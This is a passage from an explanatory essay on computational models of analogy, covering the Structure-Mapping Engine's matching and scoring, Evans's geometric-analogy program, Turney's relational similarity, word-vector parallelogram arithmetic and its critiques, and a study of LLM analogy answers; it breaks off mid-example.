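| GREATER (pressure) and GREATER (temperature) | PRESSURE(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee), PRESSURE(vial) with TEMPERATURE(ice cube), beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube |
| GREATER (diameter) and GREATER (temperature) | DIAMETER(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee), DIAMETER(vial) with TEMPERATURE(ice cube), beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube |
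| FLOW and FLOW | beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, pipe with bar |
| LIQUID and LIQUID | water with coffee |
| FLAT-TOP and FLAT-TOP | water with coffee |

The program stores each pair only once, however many statements suggest it, so there are five pairs of statements, four pairs of functions and five pairs of objects.

PRESSURE can match TEMPERATURE, but GREATER can match only GREATER. The reason is that a function does a different job from a relation. PRESSURE(beaker) is a way of referring to a quantity, much as "beaker" is a way of referring to an object. An analogy replaces the objects of the base with those of the target, and Falkenhainer and colleagues allow it to replace quantities in the same way. Relations are what the analogy is supposed to preserve, so they have to be identical. (The analogy therefore depends on someone having written temperature as a function.)

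SME pairs PRESSURE(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee), which are different functions, only because the GREATER statements containing them match. For the same reason, it pairs the beaker with the coffee but never tries pairing the beaker with the heat. Patrick Winston's earlier program worked in the opposite direction, listing the possible pairings of objects and then looking for relations that fitted them. Four objects on each side give 24 complete pairings to try.

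Falkenhainer and colleagues wrote different sets of rules for different kinds of comparison. This example uses the rules for literal similarity, which match attributes as well as relations, because they show more of the algorithm. The rules for analogy would not pair LIQUID with LIQUID. But they let an attribute match when it is an argument of a larger matching statement, which is more lenient than Gentner's 1983 rule that attributes should always be discarded. This removes the difficulty with PUNCTURE(vessel), the one-place predicate that gives the cause of the water flowing out of the vessel.

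### Step 2: building consistent mappings

The 14 hypotheses cannot all hold at once because, for example, they pair the water with both the heat and the coffee. The program then combines them into *global mappings*, each one a whole interpretation of the analogy. A global mapping has to obey the one-to-one constraint and parallel connectivity, which the 1989 paper calls "support". It should also be large enough that adding any other hypothesis would break one of those constraints.

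To enforce this, the program gives each hypothesis a *conflicting set*. Writing MH(b, t) for the hypothesis that base item b matches target item t, the definition is

Conflicting(MH(b, t)) = {MH(b′, t) : b′ ≠ b} ∪ {MH(b, t′) : t′ ≠ t}

The set contains every hypothesis that gives b or t a different partner. The conflicting set for (water, coffee) contains (water, heat) and (beaker, coffee). Matching the pressure statement to the temperature statement conflicts with matching the diameter statement to it, because both matches use the single GREATER statement about heat.

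Direct conflicts are not enough. No hypothesis competes with the match between the two FLOW statements, but that match requires the water to correspond to the heat and the beaker to correspond to the coffee, and each of these rules out pairing the water with the coffee. SME therefore computes a larger set, NoGood, for each hypothesis. It consists of the hypothesis's own conflicting set together with the NoGood sets of all the matches beneath it:

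NoGood(MH) = Conflicting(MH) ∪ NoGood(MH₁) ∪ NoGood(MH₂) ∪ ...

where MH₁, MH₂ and so on are the matches between the arguments. The NoGood set for FLOW contains the pair water and coffee. The match between the two LIQUID statements needs that pair, so the program will never put FLOW and LIQUID into the same mapping.

At this stage SME also removes hypotheses that could not belong to any mapping. If PRESSURE(vial) had no match, the program would drop the match between the pressure and temperature statements, because one of its arguments would be unmatched. It also rejects a match whose arguments contradict each other. Suppose that in the base a man's flying causes him to fall, while in the target one woman's flying causes another woman to fall. Matching the two CAUSE statements would pair the man with both women, so SME rejects that match and tries the statements beneath it separately.

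The program then merges the remaining hypotheses. It begins with those that lie beneath no other, which are the five pairs of statements in the table. Each of these forms a cluster with everything beneath it.

SME first merges clusters that belong to the same larger statement in the base. The pressure difference and the flow of water are both arguments of CAUSE, so it joins their clusters, even though the target has no CAUSE statement. It then merges any other clusters that are consistent with one another, and so joins LIQUID to FLAT-TOP. The result is three global mappings:

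- **The pressure mapping** pairs the pressure difference with the temperature difference and the flow of water with the flow of heat. The beaker corresponds to the coffee, the vial to the ice cube, the water to the heat and the pipe to the bar.
- **The diameter mapping** pairs the difference in diameter with the difference in temperature. The beaker corresponds to the coffee and the vial to the ice cube.
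- **The liquid mapping** pairs the water with the coffee, because both are liquids with flat tops.

The diameter mapping is smaller than the definition requires. SME could have added the match between the two FLOW statements, since that match conflicts with nothing in the mapping. But it had already joined FLOW to the pressure difference, and it doesn't take merged clusters apart. The order of merging greatly affects the scores.

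The 1989 program keeps all of its mappings, so that another program can choose among them or use more than one. Falkenhainer and colleagues illustrate this with baseball. A National League pitcher both pitches and bats, so in the American League he seems to correspond to two people, the pitcher and the designated hitter. They suggest keeping two one-to-one mappings, one for defence and one for offence. Later experiments on people by Krawczyk, Holyoak and Hummel point to the same solution. The number of mappings can become enormous as descriptions grow, so the current program looks for only the best one or few.

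### Step 3: projecting candidate inferences

For each global mapping, SME looks for larger statements in the base that contain the matched ones. It takes whatever parts of them the target lacks, replaces the base items with their partners, and adds the result as a candidate inference. In the pressure mapping, CAUSE contains both the pressure difference and the flow of water, and both have partners. The program therefore proposes

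```
CAUSE{GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)],
      FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)}
```

This is the conclusion that a learner should draw: heat flows because the coffee is hotter than the ice cube.

The other two mappings produce no inferences, because no larger statement contains DIAMETER, LIQUID or FLAT-TOP. SME also doesn't infer from the pressure mapping that the coffee has a greater diameter than the ice cube. Although the beaker and the vial both have partners, SME doesn't project the statement about their diameters because it contains no matched statement.

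These rules also show why it matters that functions with different names can match. Suppose PRESSURE could match only PRESSURE. The pressure difference would then have no partner, but FLOW would still match FLOW, and CAUSE would still contain FLOW. SME would therefore infer that heat flows because the *pressure* in the coffee is greater than the pressure in the ice cube. It would have copied the explanation of water flow word for word instead of translating it to heat.

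The program has one safeguard at this step, and it depends only on form. SME discards an inference if it is the same as a statement in the target except that its arguments are in a different order. If the target contains the statement that the sun is more massive than the planet, for example, the program will not infer that the planet is more massive than the sun. (It makes an exception for predicates such as AND, for which order makes no difference.)

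### Placeholders for missing objects

Sometimes an inference mentions an object that has no partner in the target. Suppose the heat description had left out the flow. The temperature difference would still match the pressure difference, and SME would infer both that something flows and that the temperature difference causes it. But only the FLOW statements pair the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar, so the program would have nothing to put in their places. It would propose

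```
FLOW(coffee, ice cube, (:skolem water), (:skolem pipe))
```

The entry (:skolem water) is a placeholder for whatever plays the part of the water. The name comes from the logician Thoralf Skolem, who used such terms for things that a statement requires to exist. The inference therefore means that something flows from the coffee to the ice cube through something, without specifying either. If the unmatched item is a constant such as zero, SME can carry it over unchanged.

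PHINEAS, a program Falkenhainer built around SME, shows how a placeholder can be useful. It is designed to explain physical changes, and when it has no suitable theory it searches for an analogy. In one test it had measurements from a hot horseshoe in cold water, but no theory of heat flow. It first used SME to compare these measurements with an earlier case in which water flowed from a beaker to a vial. The two temperatures became equal in the horseshoe case, just as the two pressures had in the water case. The match paired pressure with temperature, the amount of water with heat, the beaker with the horseshoe, and the vial with the water around the horseshoe.

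PHINEAS then ran SME again on its theory of water flow, using rules that kept those pairs fixed. It had no theory of heat for the water theory to match, so the new mapping was nearly all candidate inferences. According to these, if there is an open path and the horseshoe is hotter than the water, heat flows from the horseshoe to the water at a rate that depends on the temperature difference. The open path was a placeholder corresponding to the pipe. PHINEAS searched its stored information about paths and concluded that the likely path was direct contact or immersion.

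A placeholder can also stand for something that does not exist. Falkenhainer and colleagues mention the ether, the medium that physicists once thought must carry light because other waves travel through a medium. Physicists later abandoned the idea.

### Step 4: scoring the mappings

In the last step, SME scores each mapping. It begins by giving each match hypothesis a number between 0 and 1, its *belief*, which measures how good the match is. It is not the probability that anything is true. The main rules for two statements or functions are:

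- 0.5 if they have the same predicate (0.2 if that predicate is a function)
- 0.4 if their arguments can match
- 0.3 if they are relations or attributes of the same order

A further rule covers objects as well. It adds 80% of the belief of any match directly above the hypothesis. SME combines the evidence with a simplified version of the Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for adding up evidence. If two pieces of evidence support a match with strengths a and b, the combined belief is

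1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

so the total rises with each piece of evidence but never passes 1. For FLOW, all three local rules apply, and the belief is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79. The published belief for the match between the pressure and temperature statements is 0.65, which is what 0.5 and 0.3 give without the 0.4 for matching arguments. Perhaps the program withheld it because the arguments are functions with different names.

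The published beliefs for the pressure mapping, which Falkenhainer and colleagues print in part, follow from these figures:

| Match | Sources of evidence | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| FLOW with FLOW | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.79 |
| GREATER (pressure) with GREATER (temperature) | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.65 |
| PRESSURE with TEMPERATURE (two pairs) | 0.4, and 80% of 0.65 from GREATER | 0.71 each |
| water with heat, pipe with bar | 80% of 0.79 from FLOW | 0.63 each |
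| beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube | 80% of the beliefs for FLOW, PRESSURE and DIAMETER | 0.93 each |

The *structural evaluation score* of a mapping is the sum of the beliefs of its matches. The pressure mapping scores 5.99, the diameter mapping 3.94 and the liquid mapping 2.44, so the program ranks the intended interpretation first.

SME scores systematicity by passing some of each match's belief down to the matches between its arguments. Belief accumulates on the way down, so matches at the bottom of a deep shared structure score higher than isolated ones. Winston's program instead gave one point for each shared relation, property or class, so a chain of connected relations scored no more than the same number of unrelated facts.

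In the water example, however, this rule does not separate pressure from diameter. The heat description contains no CAUSE statement, so CAUSE has no match and passes down no belief. Both GREATER matches therefore have a belief of 0.65, and both pairs of functions beneath them have 0.71. The pressure mapping wins by 2.05 points, which is the combined belief in the matches for FLOW, water with heat, and pipe with bar. It includes those matches only because SME merged FLOW with the pressure difference first. If SME had merged FLOW with the diameter difference instead, the diameter mapping would also have scored 5.99. The CAUSE statement in the base therefore decides the result in step 2, before any scoring.

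The downward rule would change the beliefs if the heat description already contained the CAUSE statement. The match between the two CAUSE statements would then have a belief of 0.79, the same as the FLOW match, and would pass 0.63 to each of its arguments. The pressure match would rise from 0.65 to 0.87 and the FLOW match from 0.79 to 0.92, while the diameter match would stay at 0.65.

The pair beaker and coffee gets part of its 0.93 belief from the diameter match, even though the pressure mapping excludes that match. SME computes beliefs for all hypotheses at once, so a match in one mapping can raise the score of a competing mapping. Without the diameter match, the pair's belief would be 0.84. This does not affect the ranking of pressure over diameter, since both mappings contain the same two pairs.

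Gentner's theory does not fix the values 0.5 and 0.8. Falkenhainer and colleagues had not systematically tested how much the results depend on them, but their first explorations suggested that the rankings were not very sensitive to the exact values. In this example the pressure mapping would rank above the diameter mapping with any positive values, because the two differ only by the matches that FLOW brings with it.

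The scores have other limits. Because each score is a sum, it grows with the size of the descriptions. It can rank several bases for one target, or several targets for one base, but it can't rank two unrelated analogies. It also ignores the candidate inferences. PHINEAS's second mapping contained a whole theory of heat flow but scored only 2.675, because so little of it matched anything already in the target. An earlier version of the program scaled the scores of all the mappings to add up to 1. Gentner and Forbus still illustrate the water example with figures that look scaled this way: 0.98 for the pressure mapping, 0.02 for diameter and 0.0004 for liquid.

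### The solar system and the atom

Falkenhainer and colleagues also ran SME on a simplified version of Rutherford's comparison, and it again found three mappings. The best, with a score of 6.03, pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and matches the difference in mass between the sun and planet to that between the nucleus and electron. SME then infers that the difference in mass and the attraction between the nucleus and electron together cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus.

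The next mapping, which scored 4.04, pairs the objects in the same way but matches the sun being hotter than the planet with the nucleus being more massive than the electron. The rules allow this because TEMPERATURE and MASS are both functions. The mapping scores lower because the two functions have different names and, more importantly, because nothing else in the atom's description matches anything connected with temperature. If the target were a home heating system, the ranking would be reversed.

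The last mapping, which scored 1.87, pairs the sun with the electron and the planet with the nucleus. It arises because one rule pairs any two expressions with the same predicate. That rule pairs the mass of the sun with the mass of the electron as well as with the mass of the nucleus, and the downward rule then pairs the bodies themselves. The score is low because no relation supports the mapping.

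### What happens without identicality

SME lets users relax some of the theory's constraints. According to Falkenhainer's (1988) *The SME User's Manual*, parallel connectivity is built into the program, while the one-to-one constraint is a default that users can switch off. Identicality and systematicity come mostly from the match rules, which users can replace. Researchers can therefore remove one assumption and see what difference it makes.

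Falkenhainer and colleagues relaxed the identicality requirement, allowing any predicate to match almost any other, and ran the water example again with one more fact, that the beaker was clear. The number of match hypotheses rose from 14 to 74, and the number of mappings from 3 to 26. Four mappings tied for the highest score, 3.71. Two of them contained all the correct correspondences of the pressure mapping, but also nonsensical ones, such as a match between the beaker's diameter and the coffee's being a liquid. The other two were based on the diameter difference. One of the candidate inferences was that the coffee's being a liquid is greater than the diameter of the ice cube.

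So structural consistency and systematicity were not enough to identify the right interpretation, even in a very small example. But the experiment only compared requiring identical predicates with having no restriction. A looser rule requiring predicates with similar meanings might have worked as well, and Falkenhainer and colleagues were already trying such rules.

### Comparing the scores with human judgments

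The scoring can also be tested against people's judgments of analogies. Falkenhainer and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people read stories and judged how sound the analogies between them were. In one story, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at Karla, a hawk, and misses. Karla offers him some feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In an analogous story, a country called Zerdia survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its attacker the computers it wants, and receives a promise of peace. In another story, which resembles Karla's only on the surface, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who then uses them on a bolt that kills the eagle.

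People judged analogies like the one between Karla and the country to be sounder than surface matches like the one with the eagle. Using its rules for analogy, SME scored the match with the country 22.4 and the match with the eagle 16.8. The eagle story still scored fairly high because it shares many relations with Karla's, such as offering feathers and making a promise. Over five such sets of stories, SME's scores agreed well with people's judgments. The evidence is modest, because there were only five sets and people had translated the stories into predicates by hand.

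### What the program leaves out

Since 1989, SME has dropped its separate rules for analogy and literal similarity, according to Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017). It now looks for matches at every level, from attributes to higher-order relations, and relies on its preference for connected structure to favor relations. It also scores candidate inferences. Gentner and Forbus report that in the past two decades its input has come mostly from other programs, such as those that process language or images, rather than from people.

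SME must be given both descriptions because it does not retrieve either one, and its scores do not depend on what the reasoner wants to know.

SME also does not check whether its inferences are true. In the solar system analogy, the base description includes the statement that gravity, which depends on the two masses, causes the sun and the planet to attract each other. ATTRACTS matches ATTRACTS, so by the rules of step 3 the program should infer that gravity causes the nucleus and the electron to attract each other. This is false, and the atom's description already attributes the attraction to opposite charges, though a human hearer might make the same mistake. (The paper mentions only the inference about what makes the electron revolve.) SME's only safeguard checks for statements with their arguments in the wrong order, so it would not catch the false inference about gravity.

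## How can a machine complete an analogy of the form A:B::C:D?

In Gentner's arithmetic example, 3:6::2:4, all that matters about the numbers is that the second in each pair is twice the first. A machine completing 3:6::2:? must find that relation itself, and other relations also hold between 3 and 6. For instance, 6 is three more than 3, and applying that relation to 2 would give 5.

The systematicity principle does not help to choose between 4 and 5. In Gentner's notation, the two relations are

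```
TWICE(6, 3)
THREE-MORE-THAN(6, 3)
```

In the analogy 3:6::2:?, the first pair fits two relations, TWICE and THREE-MORE-THAN. Both have order 1, and neither belongs to a larger system. The answer depends on which relation someone noticed and included in the description of the first pair. It is 4 if the description includes only TWICE and 5 if it includes only THREE-MORE-THAN. If the description includes both and the test offers 4 and 5 as options, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) would give them the same score, because 2:4 and 2:5 each share one relation with 3:6. Most people would presumably say 4, but the theory's rules don't explain why.

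If the test offers no options, there is a further difficulty. The target then consists of the number 2 and nothing else. SME starts by pairing statements that have the same predicate, and the target has no statements, so the program would find no matches at all. The format of the question has to supply the missing correspondences: A goes with C, and B goes with D. If someone tells the program that 3 corresponds to 2, it can carry over the first relation as

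```
TWICE((:skolem 6), 2)
```

This means that D is twice 2, which describes the answer without giving it. The machine needs a separate arithmetic step to find the number. With words, it has to search its memory instead. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, make the same distinction between producing D, which requires retrieval, and choosing D from a list, which does not. They also note that several words may be acceptable answers, which makes a machine's attempts hard to mark.

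### Geometric problems

Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, an early program for four-term analogies, avoided this difficulty by working on multiple-choice questions. It solved problems from intelligence tests, in which figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of five answer figures (Evans, 1964, *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*).

A person first typed in the coordinates of the lines and arcs in each drawing. The program split each drawing into objects and computed relations between them, such as INSIDE, ABOVE and LEFT. To test whether one object was inside another, it drew a line from a point on the first object to the edge of the drawing and counted how often the line crossed the second. An odd number meant the first object was inside. The program also worked out which objects it could rotate, resize or reflect to match one another.

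In one of Evans's examples, figure A shows a dot above a triangle, with a rectangle inside the triangle. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. ANALOGY's next step was to write one or more rules that turn A into B. One possible rule is to remove the dot and move the rectangle from inside the triangle to its left. Figure C has a dot above a larger shape with a Z inside it. The rule as written does not apply to C, because C contains no triangle or rectangle.

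The program therefore generalised each rule just enough that it still turned A into B but also turned C into one of the answers. If the rule mentions only an inner and an outer object, it leads to the answer in which the Z is to the left of the larger shape. In another answer, the dot has gone but the Z is still inside, so a rule that covers both this answer and B has to leave out the movement and keeps less detail. ANALOGY looked for the strongest rule, meaning the one that kept the most detail, because a rule with almost no detail would fit nearly anything.

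Tomai, Lovett and colleagues, in *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems*, later solved the same kind of problem with SME and without any rules. A person draws the figures in a sketching program and decides which lines make up one shape. The sketching program then computes the sizes and positions of the shapes and which ones contain or touch others. The comparison has two stages:

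1. SME compares A with B, and C with each of the five answers. Each comparison gives a list of differences.
2. SME compares the differences between A and B with the differences between C and each answer, and looks for the best match.

SME finds the differences between A and B through candidate inferences. If A has a small triangle inside a large one and B has only the large one, SME infers from A that B should also contain a small shape. Because this inference is false of B, it shows what has disappeared. SME normally draws inferences only from base to target, so Tomai and colleagues also ran the process in reverse to record anything that B has and A lacks.

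In this example, C is a shape with a small square inside. Answer 4 is the outer shape alone, and answer 5 is a single shape of a different kind. Both lack the inner shape, so they match the change from A to B equally well. To separate them, the program subtracts a penalty for any difference between C and the answer that has no counterpart between A and B. Answer 5 loses points because its outer shape has also changed, and the program correctly chooses answer 4. The penalty is largest for shapes that appear or disappear, and smallest for changes in features such as size or rotation, which may be errors in reading the sketch.

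The two stages apply identicality differently. In the first, circles match only circles. The second needs a looser rule, because the analogy may be that what happens to a circle on one side happens to a square on the other. A circle can therefore match a square, and "right of" can match "above", but the program prefers identical or closely related terms. It measures closeness using a large database of concepts.

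Evans had reported twenty problems. The new program gave the same answer as ANALOGY on eighteen and solved one that ANALOGY could not. On problem 12, it chose a rotated figure where ANALOGY had chosen a reflected one. But ANALOGY had chosen rotation over reflection in problem 19, so a program that always prefers one of the two gets one of these problems "wrong". Tomai and colleagues therefore reasonably counted their program's answer to problem 12 as correct. As with 4 and 5, two relations fit equally well, and the answer depends on a preference that the programmer built in.

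Tomai and colleagues conclude that comparing similarities and differences is enough to explain how people behave on the task. Agreement with Evans's program is only indirect evidence for this, because it does not show whether people make the same mistakes or find the same problems hard.

### The parallelogram

A different approach to four-term analogies uses no statements at all. In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space, and that the relation between two concepts is the step from one point to the other. Two pairs are analogous if their steps have the same length and direction. The four points then form a parallelogram, and the missing one is

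D = C + B − A

For example, suppose that words have these invented positions in two dimensions:

```
man = (1, 2)    woman = (2, 1)    king = (6, 5)    queen = (8, 2)
```

To complete man:woman::king:?, the rule gives (6, 5) + (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (7, 4). No word lies exactly at that point, so the solver takes the nearest word that is not already in the question, which is "queen".

The rule solves both of the problems that stopped SME. It needs no statement about the target, because it can take the same step from any starting point, and it gives a location for D instead of a description. But someone still has to choose the relation, which now depends on the scale used to place the numbers. On an ordinary ruler, the relation is adding 3, so 3:6::2:? gives 2 + 6 − 3 = 5. On a slide rule, which places numbers by their logarithms, the relation is doubling, so the same analogy gives log 2 + log 6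 − log 3 = log 4, and the answer is 4.

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths write in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020) that the parallelogram model worked well for Rumelhart and Abrahamson's small set of animal names but that few researchers took it up. To use it on a whole language, a machine needs a position for every word.

### Measuring relations from text

Before such positions became widely available, the computer scientist Peter Turney found another way to extract relations from text. His *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) distinguishes the similarity of two words from the similarity of the relations in two pairs of words. In a *near* analogy, such as mason:stone::carpenter:wood, the corresponding words are also alike, since masons resemble carpenters and stone resembles wood. In a *far* analogy, such as traffic:street::water:riverbed, the corresponding words are not alike, but traffic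 runs along a street as water runs along a riverbed.

Turney tested several methods on 374 multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. The best method that compared only the words themselves got 35%, so the test contained enough near analogies for word similarity to help, but not enough for it to do well.

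Turney and Michael Littman had earlier described the relation between two words by the phrases that join them. They took 64 joining terms, such as "of", "for" and "to", and put each between the words in both orders ("X of Y", "Y of X"). This made 128 phrases, and they counted the web pages that contained each one. If a phrase had x hits, its entry in the list was log(x + 1). Each pair of words thus had a list of 128 numbers, or a *vector*. The program compared two vectors, r₁ and r₂, by the cosine of the angle between them:

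cos θ = (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The program chose the option with the highest cosine and got 47% right.

Turney's later method, Latent Relational Analysis, found its own phrases in a collection of about 50 billion words. It also tried synonyms, replacing traffic:street with traffic:road or traffic:highway, and used a mathematical technique to smooth the counts, most of which were zero. It scored 56%, while college-bound students average about 57% on verbal SAT questions.

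The method can only compare pairs of words that people have written about together. In the earlier paper *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis*, the program got 210 questions right and 160 wrong, and skipped four because the words in the first pair, and their synonyms, never appeared together in any phrase. The method also has to be given the possible answers, because its counts measure how alike two relations are but can't generate D.

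### Arithmetic with word vectors

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig of Microsoft found that the parallelogram rule worked on word positions that a neural network had learned without any training on analogies. The network had learned to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. In the process it had assigned each word a vector, also called a word *embedding*, and similar words had similar vectors. When the researchers subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen".

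They then wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as good:better::rough:?. The program computed the vector C + B − A and, from a vocabulary of 82,000 words, returned the one whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. The best version got 39.6% right, ranging from 24% on adjectives to 62% on verbs. Word vectors made from the same text by an older method got at most 16.5% right. The newer method also beat the best earlier system at judging how well pairs of words fit a given relation.

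The questions that made these vectors famous are mostly about grammar, which limits what success on them can show. Petersen and colleagues point out that anyone given try:trying and the invented verb "zoop" can answer "zooping" without knowing what the word means.

### Problems with the vector results

In the example with invented positions, the answer was "queen" only because the solver excluded the words in the question as possible answers. The computed point, (7, 4), is 2.2 units from "queen" but 1.4 from "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found the same problem with real word vectors. When the program could return any word, it returned C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%.

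A person would also rule out the words in the question, as Linzen acknowledges. The problem is that researchers took the method's success as evidence that a relation is the same step everywhere in the space. If the step from A to B is small, the computed point stays close to C, and the nearest other word may be right whatever the direction of the step. Linzen checked this with rules that discard part of the question:

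| Rule | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on plurals |
|---|---|---|
| C + B − A | 60% | not given here |
| Nearest word to C, ignoring A and B | 24% | 70% |

Even a step in the opposite direction, C − (B − A), gave the right answer to 45% of the plural questions. A noun's plural tends to be the word closest to it, so these questions hardly test the step. The full rule beat the simpler ones in every category, so the step carries some information. But the full rule's accuracy varied between categories from 13% to 90%, and it usually fell when Linzen reversed the questions, although the step was the same length in both directions. It fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states.

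*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the problem to the steps, which differ so much from pair to pair that the direction they share is too weak to bring the computed point closer to D than to C. In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li also found that the rule and two better-performing alternatives depend on how similar the words are.

Simple geometry explains some of the failures. If a single step v stands for "is the opposite of", then adding v to "hot" should give "cold" and adding it to "cold" should give "hot", which is possible only if v is zero. If v instead leads from a city to its state, then Chicago + v and Springfield + v should both equal Illinois, so Chicago and Springfield must be the same point. No set of vectors can represent these relations exactly in this way, though a rough fit may be enough because the program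 only looks for the nearest word.

### Do people's judgments fit the geometry?

Peterson and colleagues tested the parallelogram against people's answers. They collected about 30 answers to each of several hundred questions, and used two sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, to rank every word in the vocabulary as a possible answer. A rule that ignored A and B and preferred words close to C predicted people's answers slightly better than the parallelogram did. When the two rules ranked an answer differently, the simpler rule ranked it higher in 54% of cases with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The two rules were about equally good at predicting the most common answer to each question.

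This result could reflect carelessness, because people who are rushed or confused may just write a word related to C. So Peterson and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two pairs of words were. The parallelogram predicted these ratings well for some relations, such as worker and tool (farmer:tractor). When the researchers compared only the directions of the steps between the words in each pair, it did not predict the ratings at all for synonyms, opposites, or pairs in which a thing lacks the quality named, such as harmony:discordant.

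Better word vectors might fix some of this, but two further experiments tested properties that any ordinary measure of distance must have. One is symmetry, which means that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. The experimenters showed 500 comparisons in both orders, to different people. About 25 should have shown a statistically significant difference between the orders by chance, but 75 did. People who saw angry:smile before exhausted:run rated the similarity of the relations 4.76, while those who saw the reverse order rated it 2.36. Someone who starts with angry:smile may think of something an angry person would rather not do, and that relation also fits exhausted:run. Someone who starts with exhausted:run may instead think of running as the cause of exhaustion, which doesn't fit angry:smile because smiling does not cause anger.

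The other property is the triangle inequality. If x is close to y, and y is close to z, then x cannot be very far from z. But nurse:patient::mother:baby is a good analogy, and so is mother:baby::frog:tadpole, while nurse:patient::frog:tadpole is not. To test this on ratings, Peterson and colleagues assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, s = e^(−d). The triangle inequality then becomes

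s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) · s(y, z)

Nine of the twelve sets of pairs they tried violated it by a statistically significant margin.

A mother cares for her baby and is an adult of the same species. The first relation also holds between a nurse and a patient, and the second between a frog and a tadpole. Structure-mapping can handle both comparisons if its description of mother:baby includes both relations, because each comparison can use a different one. The parallelogram model represents each pair of words by only one step, the difference between their positions. Peterson and colleagues note that a model in which words' positions change with context could avoid this objection, so the experiments count against fixed positions but not against all geometric models.

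### A defence of the parallelogram

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, posted in March 2026. The group included Thomas Griffiths, one of the three researchers behind *Parallelograms revisited*. They suggested that the parallelogram might describe good analogies well, and that people are not very good at producing them. They gave 846 of the earlier questions to six large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next. The completed analogies were rated from 1 to 7 by 390 people, and the researchers excluded raters who failed attention checks.

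People rated the answers of five of the six models higher than the human answers, by at most 0.18 points. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, for instance, the models' answer "shock" scored 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models' advantage was greater on questions where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than the human ones did, as measured with GloVe vectors. Closeness to C did not explain the advantage and, if anything, was associated with a smaller one. Less common words also earned higher ratings, but the effect of the parallelogram remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency.

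The models did better mainly because people gave a wider range of weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people, and two were worse. How well an answer fit the parallelogram still predicted which answer people preferred.

Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms, using about 123,000 analogies built from other word pairs. The share of human answers that the parallelogram rule ranked first rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. The correlation between the rule's predictions and people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which is still weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The rule that uses only closeness to C still ranked the human answers better on average. Liu and colleagues reply that averages give too much weight to a few bad misses, since 1% of the human answers account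 for half of the parallelogram rule's average rank.

The study is good evidence that the parallelogram captures part of what makes an answer good. It gives less reason to think that people or LLMs use the parallelogram to find answers. The word vectors inside the four models the researchers could examine predicted the ratings much less well than GloVe did. The study also doesn't remove the objection about pairs with several relations. In one of its examples, diary:person::biography:?, people answered "author" and LLMs answered "subject". Both answers are right, because a person writes a diary and a diary is also about a person.

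### What each approach can represent

| | Structural comparison | Phrase counts | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands for a relation | A named statement, such as INSIDE(x, y) | A list of counts for the pair | The step from A to B |
| A pair with two relations | Two separate statements | One list that mixes both | One step |
| A relation between relations | Yes | No | No |
| What it needs | A description of each pair | Text that mentions both words together | A position for each word |
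| What it gives when D is missing | A description of D | Nothing | A point near which to look for D |

The great advantage of the parallelogram method is that it covers a large vocabulary without anyone having to write down how the words are related. GloVe, for example, has vectors for more than two million words. Peterson and colleagues make this point against structure-mapping, which treats representing relations and matching them as separate problems and addresses only the second.

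Peterson and colleagues' method handles only two objects on each side. The analogy between heat and water depends on the statement that a difference in pressure causes a flow. That statement connects two others, each about several objects, and a step between two points cannot express it. They suggest that a shape made of many points might stand for a system of relations, but they did not build such a model.

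Turney proposed combining the approaches. SME has to determine whether two relations match before it can build a mapping, and a measure learned from text could identify matches between relations with different names. SME would then supply the larger structure that the measure does not capture. The measure would have to be selective, since SME produced nonsensical mappings when Falkenhainer and colleagues let almost any predicate match any other.

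## Why does the result depend on how the facts are written down?

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) matches two relations only if they have the same name, and whoever writes the descriptions chooses the names. Most facts can be written in several ways. A small change to the heat-flow example shows how much the choice matters. The result below is derived from the rules that Falkenhainer and colleagues published, not taken from a reported run of the program.

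### One fact in two forms

The published description records the difference in temperature as GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)]. Someone could just as naturally write HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube). Gentner used this very predicate in 1983 to list facts about the solar system. With that one change, the target becomes

```
HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube)
FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
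LIQUID(coffee)
FLAT-TOP(coffee)
```

The description of the water stays the same. SME would then proceed as follows:

1. **Matches.** FLOW still matches FLOW, LIQUID matches LIQUID and FLAT-TOP matches FLAT-TOP. HOTTER-THAN has no partner, because the water description does not contain that predicate, and for the same reason the two GREATER statements about the water have none either. The number of match hypotheses falls from 14 to 8.
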